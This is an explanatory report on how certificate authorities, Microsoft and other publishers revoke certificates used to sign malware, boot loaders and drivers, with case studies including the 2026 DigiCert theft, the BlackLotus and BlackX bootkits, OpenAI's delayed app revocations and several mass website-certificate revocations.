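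In the 2017 study, CAs then took a median of 38 days to revoke the certificate. Kim and colleagues had to download 215 revocation lists every day for five months to measure this, because a list contains each revocation's effective date but not the day the CA added the entry. They found 2,617 new revocations and could match 254 of the certificates to files on VirusTotal.

The median excludes certificates that CAs never revoked, so it makes CAs look faster than they were. In an earlier study that included such certificates, Kim's group estimated that 80% of compromised certificates remained a threat for more than 5.6 years after they were first used to sign malware.

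### Most certificates that sign malware stay unrevoked

Zhao and colleagues assembled the largest collection of this kind, 3.2 million signed malicious files for Windows. The files came from a public malware archive and from a security company whose samples dated from 2006 to 2024. The researchers separated clearly harmful malware, such as ransomware, from unwanted programs, such as adware. Among the malware, 228,206 files were signed with certificates from publicly trusted certificate authorities.

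Those files were signed with 11,797 certificates, of which CAs had revoked 2,072 (17.56%), about the same share as the 17% Kotzias and colleagues found in 2015. The earlier study by Kim's group found a higher share, 27 of 111 (24%). The figures are only roughly comparable because each study used a different malware collection, but they show no sign of overall improvement in a decade.

CAs seem to have become better at revoking new certificates. Most of the revocations in the 2026 study were of certificates issued in recent years, especially after 2019, while old ones remained unrevoked. One certificate from July 2013 had signed 2,089 malicious files, and its CA still hadn't revoked it.

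Zhao and colleagues also ran the files through SignTool, Microsoft's program for checking signatures, with revocation checks included. They report that 91,346 files still passed and that 178,376 had certificates nobody had revoked. Together these two figures show roughly why the other files failed:

| Result for the malicious file | Number of files | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signature still valid | 91,346 | 40% |
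| Signature invalid, certificate not revoked | At least 87,030 | At least 38% |
| Signature invalid, certificate revoked | At most 49,830 | At most 22% |

The researchers list only two errors for certificates from trusted CAs, revocation and expiry. The files in the middle row must therefore have failed because their certificates had expired and the files had no usable timestamp. Expiry apparently invalidated more of these signatures than revocation did, and malware authors could have prevented most of the expiry failures by adding a free timestamp.

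Part of the problem is that CAs mostly wait for outsiders to report abuse. In 2015, Kotzias and colleagues could find a contact for reporting abuse at only four of 17 CAs and CA brands that sold code-signing certificates. Zhao and colleagues emailed every CA they could reach about the certificates in their data. Sectigo, GlobalSign and Entrust confirmed the reports and revoked the certificates.

### Revocations that leave malware valid

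Even when a CA revokes a certificate, it can set the effective date too late. The summary table in Kim and colleagues' paper lists 62 certificates with wrong dates, which left 402 malicious files valid. The paper's detailed analysis gives lower figures, 45 certificates and 250 files, without explaining the difference. The dates were between one day and 1,019 days late.

By the lower figures, about 5% of soft revocations had the wrong date. The true share is probably higher, because the researchers could recognise a wrong date only if they had a malicious file signed before that date.

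Zhao and colleagues examined 1,354 revoked certificates that had signed timestamped malicious files. The effective revocation date was wrong for 322 of them (23.78%), which left 2,792 malicious files valid. CAs had used hard revocation for 941 of the certificates, a much larger share than in Kim and colleagues' data, though that older sample also included certificates revoked for reasons unrelated to malware.

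The date of a hard revocation can't be too late, so all 322 errors must be among the other 413 certificates. When CAs picked a later date for a certificate that had signed malware, the date was too late 78% of the time. This is a strong argument for making hard revocation the default in malware cases, at least when the certificate's owner can re-sign its legitimate programs with a new certificate.

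Kim (2020), in *Understanding Adversary Behavior and Security Threats in Public Key Infrastructures*, attributes the wrong dates partly to CAs misunderstanding the system and partly to the difficulty of the task. To choose a soft date correctly, a CA has to know when the thief first used the key, but it has no record of what the key has signed. Kim and colleagues suggested a public log where publishers would record every program they release. A signed program missing from the log would suggest that the key was stolen, and the program's timestamp would help the CA choose the date.

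CAs have an easier choice when they discover that they issued a certificate to an impostor. They used hard revocation in about 96.5% of these cases. Zhao and colleagues argue that they should always use it, since an impostor has no legitimate programs to protect.

### Certificates that nobody can check or revoke

Kim and colleagues found that 788 of the 145,582 certificates in their data, about 0.5%, contained no address where Windows could check their revocation status. Most were issued by the certificate authority Thawte before 2003, but one dated from 2014. All had expired, so nobody could use them to sign new programs, but their signatures on timestamped malware could remain valid forever. Windows generally accepts a certificate when it can't check its status, a policy called soft-fail, so it presented test files signed with these certificates as normal, trusted programs.

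Other certificates gave an address for their revocation list that no longer worked, and thirteen lists were unavailable throughout the five months of the study. One reseller had stopped selling certificates and let its web domain lapse, and the domain was for sale. The CAs' rules required software to treat a program as unsigned if it couldn't check whether the certificate had been revoked, but Windows didn't follow that rule.

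Some CAs undid their own revocations. Kim and colleagues found 278 certificates that had been added to revocation lists and later removed. One CA replied that its system had been removing certificates once they expired. This is normal for website certificates, but with code-signing certificates it can make the signatures on timestamped malware valid again.

Nineteen certificates from GoDaddy and a related company were listed as revoked on the CA's revocation list but reported as good by its status server. Windows checked the server first and skipped the list after a "good" response, so it accepted malware signed with those certificates.

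Zhao and colleagues describe a more lasting problem that they call ghost certificates. These have signed malware, and the CA may know it, but the CA can no longer revoke them. It happens in this way:

1. A CA uses an intermediate certificate to issue a publisher's certificate.
2. Somebody uses the publisher's certificate to sign and timestamp malware.
3. The intermediate expires. Some CAs follow a European standard that requires them to destroy its private key at that point.
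4. Somebody reports the malware, but the CA can't publish a revocation that Windows will accept, because Windows by default expects the same intermediate to sign it.
5. The malware's signature remains valid, because its timestamp shows that somebody made it before the certificates expired.

A leading CA confirmed to the researchers that it couldn't revoke some of the certificates they had reported for this reason. Of the 9,725 certificates that had signed malware and were still unrevoked, 3,789, or 38.96%, met the conditions for being ghosts. In 3,545 cases the issuing certificate had expired, and in 35 the CA had revoked it. Another 411 came from CAs that had shut down, such as StartCom. (These groups overlap.)

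The number of ghost certificates will grow, because every intermediate expires eventually. The researchers see this as one reason why revocation rates have stagnated. It can only be a partial explanation, because CAs could still have revoked the other 5,936 certificates. Even without the ghosts, the share revoked would have been only about 26%:

2,072 / (11,797 − 3,789) = 0.259

Zhao and colleagues want Microsoft to let CAs sign revocations with a separate key that they can replace when it expires. That would help CAs that still exist, but someone else would have to sign revocations for those that have closed.

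The paper's claim that ghost certificates are effectively impossible to revoke, because Windows has no other way to learn of a revocation, seems too strong. Kotzias and colleagues describe a store of untrusted certificates on each Windows computer, and Windows rejects any program whose certificate is in it. Microsoft also blocked eMudhra's weak intermediate certificates itself in October 2026. It could presumably block the worst ghost certificates without the CA's help, although it would need a reliable way to decide which ones to block.

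### How criminals outlast the loss of a certificate

Revoking a certificate doesn't stop its holder from using another. Kotzias and colleagues found that OutBrowse, an operation that distributed unwanted programs, had used 40 companies in six countries to get 97 certificates from five CAs. If one CA had revoked a certificate, OutBrowse could have signed its next program with any of the other 96.

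Zhao and colleagues looked for this pattern by grouping certificates that shared a public key or had very similar names. They used the language model GPT-4 to match names that simpler methods would miss. Of the 23,252 certificates that had signed malware or unwanted programs, 59% belonged to 3,484 holders that each had more than one.

Many holders of several certificates were not trying to evade anything. Companies renew their certificates, and some sign each program twice so that it works on both old and new versions of Windows. Others were honest companies that had several keys stolen. Better evidence of evasion comes from 315 groups in which CAs had revoked some certificates that signed malware but left others active.

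In one of these groups, antivirus programs first detected the malware on June 25, 2021. Sectigo then hard-revoked the holder's two oldest certificates. The holder later obtained 16 more from Sectigo under fake identities, and Sectigo eventually revoked only seven of them.

Industry rules are supposed to prevent this. A CA must keep a database of certificates it has revoked for signing malware, and refuse new ones to anyone it has found to have signed malware on purpose. But a small change to the applicant's name can be enough to get past the check. Some applicants replaced a capital "I" with a lowercase "l", which looks the same in many typefaces. Others used a special space character that looks like an ordinary one. Each CA's database is internal, so a criminal can also apply to a different CA. Of the 3,484 holders, 1,255 had certificates from more than one CA.

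Criminals who don't want to deceive a CA themselves can buy a certificate on the black market. Kim and colleagues cite prices of $350 to $1,000 for an ordinary certificate and $1,600 to $3,000 for an extended validation (EV) certificate. Replacing a revoked certificate therefore costs criminals money, but probably not a prohibitive amount for a profitable operation.

Sawabe, Hayashi and Koike (2024), in *P-Wave of Malicious Code Signing*, found signs that sellers stockpile certificates. They examined malicious MSIX packages and found that someone had often used the same certificate earlier to sign a harmless, well-known program, then uploaded that program to an online malware scanner. The uploader was probably a seller checking that antivirus products accepted the certificate. The first malicious package appeared two days to seven months later.

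This testing gives defenders a chance to act early. By March 2024 the researchers had found three certificates that a suspected seller had tested but nobody had yet used in these attacks. Attackers used all three in April. If a CA revokes such a certificate before its first malicious use, there are no installed copies of malware signed with it to recall.

### The theft of certificates from DigiCert

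In April 2026, an attacker tricked DigiCert into handing over EV certificates that customers had ordered but not yet received. Posing as a customer in a support chat, the attacker sent a malicious program disguised as a screenshot. The program infected the computers of two support employees, who could view customers' accounts. Those accounts included the codes for collecting approved certificates, and anyone with a code could collect the certificate.

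Help Net Security's *DigiCert breached via malicious screensaver file* (2026) summarises DigiCert's incident report, and VPNCentral's *DigiCert breach exposed EV code signing certificates* gives a day-by-day timeline:

| Date in April 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | The attacker contacts DigiCert's support staff |
| 3 | DigiCert finds and isolates one infected computer |
| 4 | The attacker is active on another support computer, which has no working security software |
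| 5 | DigiCert receives the first outside report of an abused certificate |
| 14 | DigiCert finds the other infected computer |
| 17 | DigiCert revokes the last of 60 certificates |

DigiCert linked 27 of the 60 certificates to the attacker. Outsiders had reported 11 of these after finding malware signed with them, and DigiCert found the other 16 itself. It revoked the remaining 33 as a precaution because it couldn't confirm that the customers controlled them. The malware was Zhong Stealer, which criminals have used to steal cryptocurrency.

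DigiCert says it revoked every certificate within 24 hours of discovering it. That is much faster than the 2017 median of 38 days, but Kim and colleagues counted from the first antivirus detection of the malware, not from the issuer's discovery of the certificate. DigiCert took 12 days from the first outside report to the last revocation.

The dates are also hard to reconcile with the 24-hour claim. VPNCentral puts all 60 revocations between April 14 and 17, at least nine days after the first report. If that is correct, DigiCert must have counted "discovery" from when it confirmed the abuse, not from when someone first reported it. Or DigiCert may have revoked the first few certificates earlier than VPNCentral's account suggests. DigiCert (2026) later said only that it had "quickly revoked" the certificates.

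DigiCert handled the effective dates well. According to the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, it set them to the day of issue. These were therefore hard revocations, so no malware signed with the certificates could remain valid because of an earlier timestamp. The choice was easier than in most thefts of a publisher's key because customers had not yet received the certificates that the attacker collected, and had presumably signed no programs with them.

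DigiCert called itself "lucky" that a security researcher had reported the abuse and kept in touch with its support team, which helped it find the other infected computer. SecurityWeek's *DigiCert Revokes Certificates After Support Portal Hack* reports that DigiCert has since stopped support staff from seeing the collection codes and restricted the file types people can send in a support chat.

None of these accounts gives the number of infected computers or how many of them received the revocations. The 12 days therefore measure only how fast DigiCert acted, and the malware may have kept running on some computers for much longer.

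### Whether the malware still runs

Some of the 91,346 malicious files with valid signatures may not be working threats. Zhao and colleagues included a file only if at least three antivirus products on VirusTotal had flagged it, which means many computers would probably block it regardless of its signature. On average, about 37 products flagged each piece of malware signed with a stolen key. Many of the files are also years old and may no longer be on anyone's computer.

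Windows can block a file even if its signature is valid. One ghost certificate had signed more than 60 harmless programs before somebody used it to sign malware, including a file linked to the hacking group APT27. Windows blocks that file. Other malware signed with the same certificate still passes Windows' signature check, though the paper doesn't report whether Windows blocks it in some other way.

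Malware can still work after it loses its valid signature. More than four-fifths of the signed malware in the 2026 study never had a valid signature, often because somebody had copied the signature from another program. Attackers distributed it anyway, presumably because enough people ignore the warning. Revocation also doesn't delete anything, so malware that is already running can stay on the computer until antivirus software or the owner removes it.

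These studies count each different file once, whether it is on one computer or a million. Revoking a certificate that signed one widespread program could therefore affect more computers than revoking a certificate that signed 2,000 rare programs. None of the studies measured how complete a recall was, which would have required observing computers and recording which programs stopped running after a revocation.

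Antivirus software can act faster than CAs because it doesn't need their agreement, but it also makes mistakes. In spring 2026, in an incident unrelated to the theft, Microsoft Defender wrongly identified DigiCert's genuine root certificates as malware and removed them from some Windows computers. Microsoft corrected the error in an update, and DigiCert said that Defender should automatically restore the certificates it had removed.

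## Revoking boot loaders and drivers

An operating system can usually check an ordinary program's certificate over the internet, but it isn't running yet when a computer starts. The firmware, software built into the motherboard, runs first and loads a boot loader, a small program that starts the operating system. The operating system then loads drivers, which let it control hardware such as printers and graphics cards. A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *Long-Lived Vulnerability in Microsoft Secure Boot* (2026) asked how to revoke a boot program on a machine that has no internet access at that point. The machine can refuse the program only if it already holds an instruction to do so.

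Attackers value this stage because code that runs first can switch off protections that load later. Malware that does this is called a bootkit. The US National Security Agency (NSA) warned in its *BlackLotus Mitigation Guide* (2023) that a computer that has booted with the BlackLotus bootkit needs a complete reinstallation. Microsoft stressed that attackers can install BlackLotus only after gaining administrator rights or physical access. They use it to stay hidden on a computer they already control.

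### The forbidden list in the firmware

Secure Boot is the firmware feature that decides which boot programs may run, based on two lists in the motherboard's memory. The allowed list contains trusted certificates and the hashes of individual programs, and the forbidden list (DBX) contains those the firmware must refuse. A boot program runs only if the allowed list covers it and the forbidden list doesn't, as ESET's *Forgotten UEFI shims undermining Secure Boot* explains. Most PC makers put Microsoft's certificates on the allowed list at the factory, so Microsoft in effect decides which boot programs can run on most PCs, including many that run Linux.

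Microsoft also manages the forbidden list. A new entry normally reaches a Windows computer like this:

1. Microsoft adds the hash of a boot program, or occasionally a whole certificate, to the list.
2. It signs the update with a key that the firmware accepts for changes to the two lists.
3. Windows downloads the update and passes it to the firmware.
4. The firmware checks the signature and stores the new entries.
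5. The next time the computer starts, the firmware refuses any boot program that matches an entry.

Browser makers send out their revocation lists in a similar way, but they wrote the software that receives them. Microsoft depends on firmware from many PC makers, and some of it fails to store the update.

The forbidden list is also short of space. Firmware typically has 32 kB for it, less than a hundredth the size of Firefox's full file of revoked website certificates. In 2020, researchers found a flaw called BootHole in GRUB, a boot loader that many Linux systems use. Revoking the affected programs added three certificates and 150 hashes to the list, which took up 10 kB. Earlier entries could bring the total to almost 15 kB, so two more flaws on that scale would have exceeded the 32 kB limit.

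Linington reports in *Microsoft documents Windows 11 27H2 with PQC UEFI Secure Boot* that Microsoft's plans for future PCs include 256 KB of firmware storage. That should ease the shortage, although the firmware's other settings probably have to share the space. It won't help PCs already in use.

Blocking versions takes much less space than blocking files, because one version number can replace hundreds of file hashes. Newer copies of Windows Boot Manager, the boot loader for Windows, contain a security version number, and the firmware stores the lowest acceptable one. If the minimum is 7, a copy numbered 6 will not run. Linux boot loaders have a similar system. However, Windows Boot Manager itself makes this comparison, so the method cannot block copies that Microsoft released before it added the check.

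### When a computer refuses its own boot loader

A mistaken entry in the forbidden list can stop a computer from starting, and then it can't download a correction. Recovery discs and USB drives may fail too, because they contain their own boot loaders. A similar mistake in a browser's list only makes some websites unreachable until the next update.

Microsoft's *How to manage the Windows Boot Manager revocations for Secure Boot changes* (2023) warns that owners can't reverse its main revocation while they keep using Secure Boot. Reformatting the disk doesn't remove the revocation entries, which are stored on the motherboard. If the computer won't start, the owner has to open the firmware settings, turn off Secure Boot and restore the factory lists. The computer is then vulnerable to bootkits until the owner repairs Windows and turns Secure Boot back on.

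The guide describes several kinds of machine on which the revocation causes problems. Some VMware virtual machines would not start after it. HP computers with the Sure Start security feature need new firmware first, and Microsoft blocked the revocation on Arm-based PCs because of faults in Qualcomm's firmware. The guide recommends that organisations test one device of each type before going further. If a device's firmware can't store the update and its maker no longer supports it, Microsoft advises getting a newer device.

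### Fixing a program leaves its old versions trusted

When a company fixes a flaw in a boot loader, the update replaces the copy on each owner's disk. The old version's signature remains valid, so firmware that accepted the old version still does. An attacker who has gained control of an updated computer can therefore install the old version, unless somebody has revoked it.

An attacker gains little from installing an outdated version of most programs, because anyone who can install an old word processor on a computer could just as easily install malware. An outdated boot loader with a flaw is more useful, because the firmware will run it and the attacker can then use the flaw to get past Secure Boot.

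The number of computers with the flawed program installed is therefore a poor guide to how many are exposed. Even if every user of a flawed boot loader installs the update and no working copy of the old version remains on their disks, every PC that trusts the old signature is still exposed, including PCs that never had the program installed.

In an advisory about flawed boot software, Sarvepalli (2026) separates repair from revocation, telling administrators to install the repaired software and then check that the forbidden list blocks the old versions. The motherboard maker Gigabyte responded by promising to drop one of its tools from its update package, which would delist the tool but not block existing copies.

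### One flaw from 2022 to 2026

The flaw with the best-documented history is CVE-2022-21894 (Baton Drop), in Windows Boot Manager. The early dates below come from ESET's *BlackLotus UEFI bootkit* (2023), and the revocation dates come from Microsoft's guide.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| January 2022 | Microsoft fixes the flaw in an update |
| August 2022 | Code that exploits the old versions is public |
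| October 6, 2022 | BlackLotus is on sale on hacking forums |
| March 1, 2023 | ESET confirms that BlackLotus works on fully updated Windows 11 computers |
| May 9, 2023 | Microsoft offers a revocation that owners have to turn on by hand |
| April 9, 2024 | Microsoft changes its method and offers to revoke the whole certificate |
| July 9, 2024 | Microsoft encourages customers to start applying the revocation |
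| Early 2026 | Attackers use a similar bootkit, BlackX, against diplomatic organisations |
| October 19, 2026 | The certificate expires |

The seller of BlackLotus, a $5,000 bootkit, advertised that Microsoft couldn't put the vulnerable boot loaders on the forbidden list because there were hundreds and people still used them. In June 2023, the NSA agreed that there were too many to fit on the list. The NSA published eight hashes that administrators could add themselves, but advised against relying on them because the makers of BlackLotus could quickly switch to another old boot loader.

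Microsoft's first revocation, 16 months after the patch, also tried to list the vulnerable boot managers. In April 2024 it gave up on that and chose to revoke the certificate behind all of them, which Microsoft had used since 2011. One entry then blocks every old boot manager, but it blocks the harmless ones as well, so each computer needs a replacement first. The Microsoft guide sets out this order:

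1. Add a new certificate, from 2023, to the allowed list.
2. Install a boot manager signed with the new certificate.
3. Update the recovery drives.
4. Add the 2011 certificate to the forbidden list.
5. Raise the minimum version number in the firmware.

If somebody revoked the old certificate before replacing the boot manager, the computer would reject the only boot manager it had. Microsoft therefore designed the firmware and boot manager changes so that administrators can't apply them in the wrong order.

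Microsoft plans to eventually revoke the certificate automatically on every computer that can take the update, with no way to opt out. It has promised at least six months' notice, and as of late August 2026 it hadn't set a date. If it keeps that promise, automatic revocation can't begin before late February 2027, more than five years after the patch.

The delay left computers open to BlackX, a bootkit that the Russian security company Kaspersky reported in October 2026. Kaspersky's *New BlackX UEFI bootkit exploiting Baton Drop* (2026) says that BlackX resembles BlackLotus and relies on the same flaw. Attackers had used it in Tajikistan, Uzbekistan and Turkmenistan, and Kaspersky suspects APT41, a hacking group with links to the Chinese state. According to The Hacker News' *BlackX UEFI Bootkit Bypasses Secure Boot on Patched Windows Systems Missing Revocations* (2026), BlackX could get past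 Secure Boot on computers that had the 2022 patch, because their owners had not carried out the manual steps.

The attacks may not all have succeeded. Haberler's *Kaspersky, Orta Asya'daki diplomatik kuruluşları hedef alan BlackX'i tespit etti* (2026) reports that Kaspersky's security product blocked the attack. Secure Boot would not have protected Kaspersky's customers.

Microsoft doesn't appear to have published how many computers have applied the revocation. Kaspersky's researchers thought it likely that "few organizations" had understood the need for the manual steps, but they were judging the attackers' reasoning and didn't measure adoption. Windows records a successful revocation in each computer's event log, so a company can count its own machines. The share of all Windows computers reached by this recall is unknown but probably low, because the revocation is off by default, takes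 several steps and can stop a computer from starting.

### Why the certificate's expiry changed nothing

The 2011 certificate expired on October 19, 2026, but firmware continued to accept the old boot managers because Secure Boot ignores expiry dates and checks only its two lists. A boot loader therefore doesn't need the trusted timestamp that an ordinary Windows program needs for its signature to stay valid after its certificate expires.

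Another of Microsoft's 2011 certificates, used to sign other companies' boot programs, expired on June 27, 2026. ESET notes that Microsoft kept signing new programs with it until that day because they would still run after it expired.

Ignoring a certificate's expiry date is sensible for a program that a computer can't start without. If firmware enforced expiry, every PC that still used a boot manager signed under the old certificate would have failed to start on October 20, and most owners would not have known why.

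Expiry may make later revocations harder. The key Microsoft used to sign changes to the allowed and forbidden lists also had a 2011 certificate, listed as expiring in June 2026. Microsoft says PCs made since 2012 may contain the old certificates and need the 2023 replacements. Most get them automatically, but some firmware can't accept them and has no fix. Those computers will still start and receive ordinary Windows updates. But Microsoft says they won't get new entries for the forbidden list, so if researchers find another dangerous boot loader in 2028, these PCs will go on trusting it.

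### Eleven forgotten boot loaders

Microsoft can revoke an old boot loader only if somebody remembers that it exists. In February 2026, ESET reported 11 old shims that attackers could use to bypass Secure Boot. A shim is a small boot loader that Microsoft signs so that Linux and other third-party software can start on a PC with Secure Boot. Some came from well-known versions of Linux, others from tools for diagnosing PC faults, and one from software for Finland's school-leaving exams. They endangered any PC that trusted Microsoft's certificate for third-party boot programs, even if its owner had never used the software.

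Programmers had fixed one of the flaws in the shared source code about ten years earlier. But companies had made their own versions of the shim, and many never updated them, according to CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws. Microsoft had not revoked the old versions, so they could still run on fully patched computers. Schneier on Security published sharp criticism of Microsoft for leaving them trusted after the flaws became known.

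Microsoft revoked all 11 shims on June 9, 2026, 113 days after ESET's report and three weeks later than planned. Windows computers should receive these revocations automatically, unlike the one for BlackLotus. Eleven hashes take up very little space, and presumably few people still needed such old shims to start their computers.

Nobody knows how many more there are, because the public record of newly approved shims began in 2017, after Microsoft had been signing them for years. ESET wants similar records for all third-party boot programs, since shims are not the only ones with such flaws.

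### Why Windows has loaded drivers with revoked certificates

Drivers run in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where malware can hide its activity from antivirus software. Since Vista, 64-bit Windows has required drivers to be signed by a publisher with a trusted certificate. Gen Digital's *DirtyMoe* reports tests from 2021 in which Windows still loaded a malicious driver after the certificate authority had revoked the certificate used to sign it.

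Windows could trace a driver's signature to a trusted CA using certificates stored on the computer, but it didn't look for revocations. As with boot loaders, part of the reason is that Windows loads some drivers before it has a network connection and has to check them quickly. Microsoft also wanted old hardware to keep working.

To test whether the lack of a connection was the whole explanation, the researchers installed the CA's revocation list on the computer by hand and restarted it. The driver still loaded. Installing a list the same way did make Windows block an ordinary program that asked for administrator rights. Windows apparently never checked the list for drivers, even when it was on the disk.

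Revoked certificates therefore remained useful to criminals for years. A CA revoked one belonging to Shanghai Yulian Software in April 2011, less than a month after it became valid. The antivirus company Avast recorded 10,500 detections of files signed with it over about eight years, with peaks in 2017 and 2020, and three-quarters of them were drivers. The detections don't measure the number of infected computers, but they show that attackers still found the certificate worth using. Another certificate in the study had a revocation that took effect one second after its start date, which was in practice a hard revocation, but Windows could still load drivers signed with it.

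Microsoft tries to fill this gap with its vulnerable driver blocklist, which Windows stores on the computer and checks before loading a driver. An entry can cover a single file, a range of versions or a certificate. The list includes legitimate companies' drivers with dangerous flaws, since attackers can install those on a victim's computer, as they can with an old boot loader. At first Windows applied the list mainly on computers with certain security features, such as memory integrity, which protects the kernel from unapproved code. Microsoft turned it on by default in the 2022 update to Windows 11.

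Microsoft has updated its vulnerable driver blocklist unevenly. In 2022 the security analyst Will Dormann found that Windows 10 computers had received no new entries since 2019, and Microsoft then repaired the update process. At the time, Microsoft said it normally updated the list once or twice a year, so a driver newly found to be vulnerable could remain usable for months. Microsoft also leaves out some vulnerable drivers because blocking them could make hardware fail or crash Windows. Administrators who accept that risk can download a fuller list and apply it themselves.

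The driver blocklist also depends on the security of the boot process. ESET found that BlackLotus could disable memory integrity and then load its own driver. On a computer that still trusts the old boot managers, an attacker with administrator rights may therefore be able to get around the blocklist as well.

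## Delaying revocation to protect legitimate users

Revoking a certificate can stop every program or website that depends on it, including harmless ones, as HP's customers found in 2020 when their printers stopped working. Publishers and certificate authorities (CAs) therefore often announce a revocation and then wait while legitimate users switch to copies with a new certificate. During this delay, anyone who stole the old key can keep using it.

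An invented example gives a sense of how long it is worth waiting. Suppose that a thief may have copied the signing key of an app with a million users, and that half of the people who still have an old copy update it each week. Revoking at once would break a million copies. After one week it would break 500,000, and after four weeks 62,500. Suppose also that there is a 5% chance that the thief really has the key, and that such a thief would infect 200 computers a day with a fake version of the app. Each week of waiting then causes 70 infections on average:

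0.05 × 200 × 7 = 70

The first week's wait prevents 500,000 broken apps, or about 7,100 for each infection it allows. The fourth week's prevents only 62,500, or about 900 for each infection. If one infection does as much harm as 1,000 broken apps, the publisher should wait three weeks and then revoke. A publisher that has another way to stop the thief's fake apps can wait longer. OpenAI made this argument twice in 2026.

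### OpenAI's two certificate changes

On March 31, 2026, hackers who had taken over a developer's account published two infected versions of Axios, a free code library that many programs use to fetch data over the web. Google linked the wider campaign to a North Korean group, according to Axios' *OpenAI flags software supply chain scare* (the news site is unrelated to the library). That day, an automated process that signed OpenAI's Mac apps downloaded an infected version. The process therefore had access to the company's certificate and to the credentials for notarization, Apple's automated malware scan and approval.

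The certificate covered the ChatGPT app, the Atlas browser and two forms of the programming tool Codex. OpenAI concluded that the malware had probably failed to steal it, partly because of when the malware ran and when the process loaded the certificate. The company decided to replace the certificate anyway. On April 10 it set the revocation for May 8, which was 38 days after the exposure. OpenAI called this a 30-day window for users, though it was actually 28 days. Its reasons for waiting were these:

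1. OpenAI had blocked new notarizations of apps signed with the old certificate.
2. It had checked past notarizations and found none that it hadn't expected, so a thief was unlikely to have a notarized fake ready.
3. Any new fake would lack notarization, and macOS would block it by default.
4. Revoking the certificate immediately might also block genuine apps that users hadn't updated yet.

OpenAI promised to revoke sooner if it found signs of misuse.

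The notarization block made waiting much safer. But Mac users can get past a missing notarization more easily than a revoked certificate, so revoking the certificate earlier would have given some protection to the people most likely to fall for a fake app. A month's wait was still reasonable because OpenAI doubted that anyone had the key.

The promise to revoke sooner was less useful than it may have seemed, because it depended on somebody noticing the misuse. If Mac malware signed with a stolen key went undetected as long as such malware does on Windows, about two months on average, the window would usually have closed before anyone reported the misuse.

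On May 13, five days after the date of the first revocation, OpenAI announced a second. Malware in another free code library, TanStack, had infected two employees' computers and stolen credentials from some of the company's internal code repositories, which contained signing certificates for its apps. After the Axios incident, OpenAI had begun introducing stricter controls on outside code, but the two computers didn't have them yet.

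OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) gives the same reasons for waiting and repeats the promise to act sooner if necessary.

| | After Axios | After TanStack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Announcement | April 10 | May 13 |
| Planned revocation | May 8 | June 12 |
| Notice given to users | 28 days | 30 days |
| Signing keys exposed | Mac | Mac, Windows, iOS and Android |
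| Evidence of theft | OpenAI thought theft unlikely | Attackers stole some credentials from repositories that held certificates |

The version numbers in the two notices show that the second revocation applied to the certificate OpenAI had introduced in April. Mac users who had updated promptly the first time had to update again.

OpenAI allowed slightly more time in the second case, although theft was more likely. The notarization argument also doesn't cover Windows, where ordinary programs need no such approval. A thief with the Windows key could have signed malware that named OpenAI as its publisher. In its notice, OpenAI gave no revocation date for the Windows certificate and told Windows users they didn't need to do anything. That may be because a Windows revocation can take effect from a chosen date, leaving copies timestamped before that date valid.

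### What happened to old copies

According to both notices, old versions would stop receiving updates and support on the revocation date and "may not be functional." The notices are inconsistent about whether macOS would block copies that users had already opened, because one passage refers to launches in general and another only to first-time launches.

The June date had not changed when the day arrived. That evening, Onizuka (2026) warned readers in *ChatGPT sur Mac* that the app would stop working overnight unless they updated it. OpenAI's notices don't confirm that either revocation took place on schedule.

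The clearest sign that old copies broke is an undated complaint on the Apple Developer Forums, *Apple trashed CODEX this morning*. The owner of a Mac mini reported finding Codex in the Trash and said that none of ChatGPT's suggested fixes worked. An Apple engineer, who didn't want to speak for another company, replied with a link to OpenAI's notice about Axios.

If the engineer was right about the cause, this Mac went beyond what OpenAI had warned of by moving an installed program to the Trash instead of just refusing to open it. A single complaint can't show how many people lost an app. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published how many users still had old versions on either date, so outsiders can't judge whether a month was long enough.

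### Three mass revocations of website certificates

OpenAI could choose its own dates, but CAs that issue website certificates have to follow industry deadlines, and they depend on thousands of customers to install replacements. A CA must revoke a certificate within 24 hours if it can no longer rely on its check that the customer controls the domain, and within five days if the certificate breaks the industry's rules or the CA's own published policies. Let's Encrypt, DigiCert and GoDaddy have each missed one of these deadlines after a mistake, rather than a stolen key, affected tens of thousands of certificates or more.

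| CA | Certificates affected | Deadline | Revoked in time | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Let's Encrypt, 2020 | 3,048,289 | 5 days, ending March 5 | 1,706,950 (56%) | Left over a million in place |
| DigiCert, 2024 | 83,267 | 24 hours, ending July 30 | None | Revoked all by August 3 |
| GoDaddy, 2026 | 404,607 | 5 days, ending October 18 | 170,566 (42%) | Finished on October 21 |

These figures don't show when browsers began to reject the certificates.

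Let's Encrypt issues free certificates, mostly to software that requests and renews them automatically. Its mistake concerned CAA records, in which a domain's owner lists the CAs that may issue certificates for it. Let's Encrypt had to recheck these records if more than eight hours had passed since it confirmed who controlled the domain. When a request covered several domains that needed rechecking, a bug made its software check one of them several times and skip the others, according to Let's Encrypt's *2020.02.29 CAA Rechecking Bug* (2020).

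Customers replaced more than 1.7 million certificates in less than 48 hours, and Let's Encrypt revoked the old ones. It also revoked 445 certificates, about one in 7,000 of the total, for domains whose records prohibited it from issuing them. These were the most likely to be a security problem. Let's Encrypt did not revoke the rest because doing so could have broken many websites. Those certificates were valid for only 90 days, so the last would expire by the end of May.

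The affected certificates outnumbered the websites at risk because about a million of the certificates were duplicates, covering the same domains as others on the list (Let's Encrypt, 2020).

DigiCert left out a required underscore when checking that some customers controlled their domains. To prove control, a customer can add a random code from DigiCert to the domain's public records. One version of this check requires an underscore before the code so that it can't match a real web address. The omission affected about 0.4% of the relevant checks (DigiCert, 2024). The code contained at least 150 random binary digits, so an accidental match was practically impossible, but the 24-hour rule still applied.

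In its first report, on Mozilla Bugzilla, DigiCert didn't expect to miss the deadline. The main events, in UTC, come from Rowley (2024), in *DigiCert*, the company's later report on the delay:

| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| July 29, 02:17 | DigiCert files its first report |
| July 29, 22:36 | It has identified the certificates, and gives customers 24 hours |
| July 30, 11:33 | It learns that a customer, Alegeus Technologies, has asked a court to block the revocation |
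| July 30, 19:01 | The court grants a temporary restraining order |
| July 30, 19:52 | DigiCert extends the deadline for all customers |
| August 3, 19:30 | End of the extended deadline |

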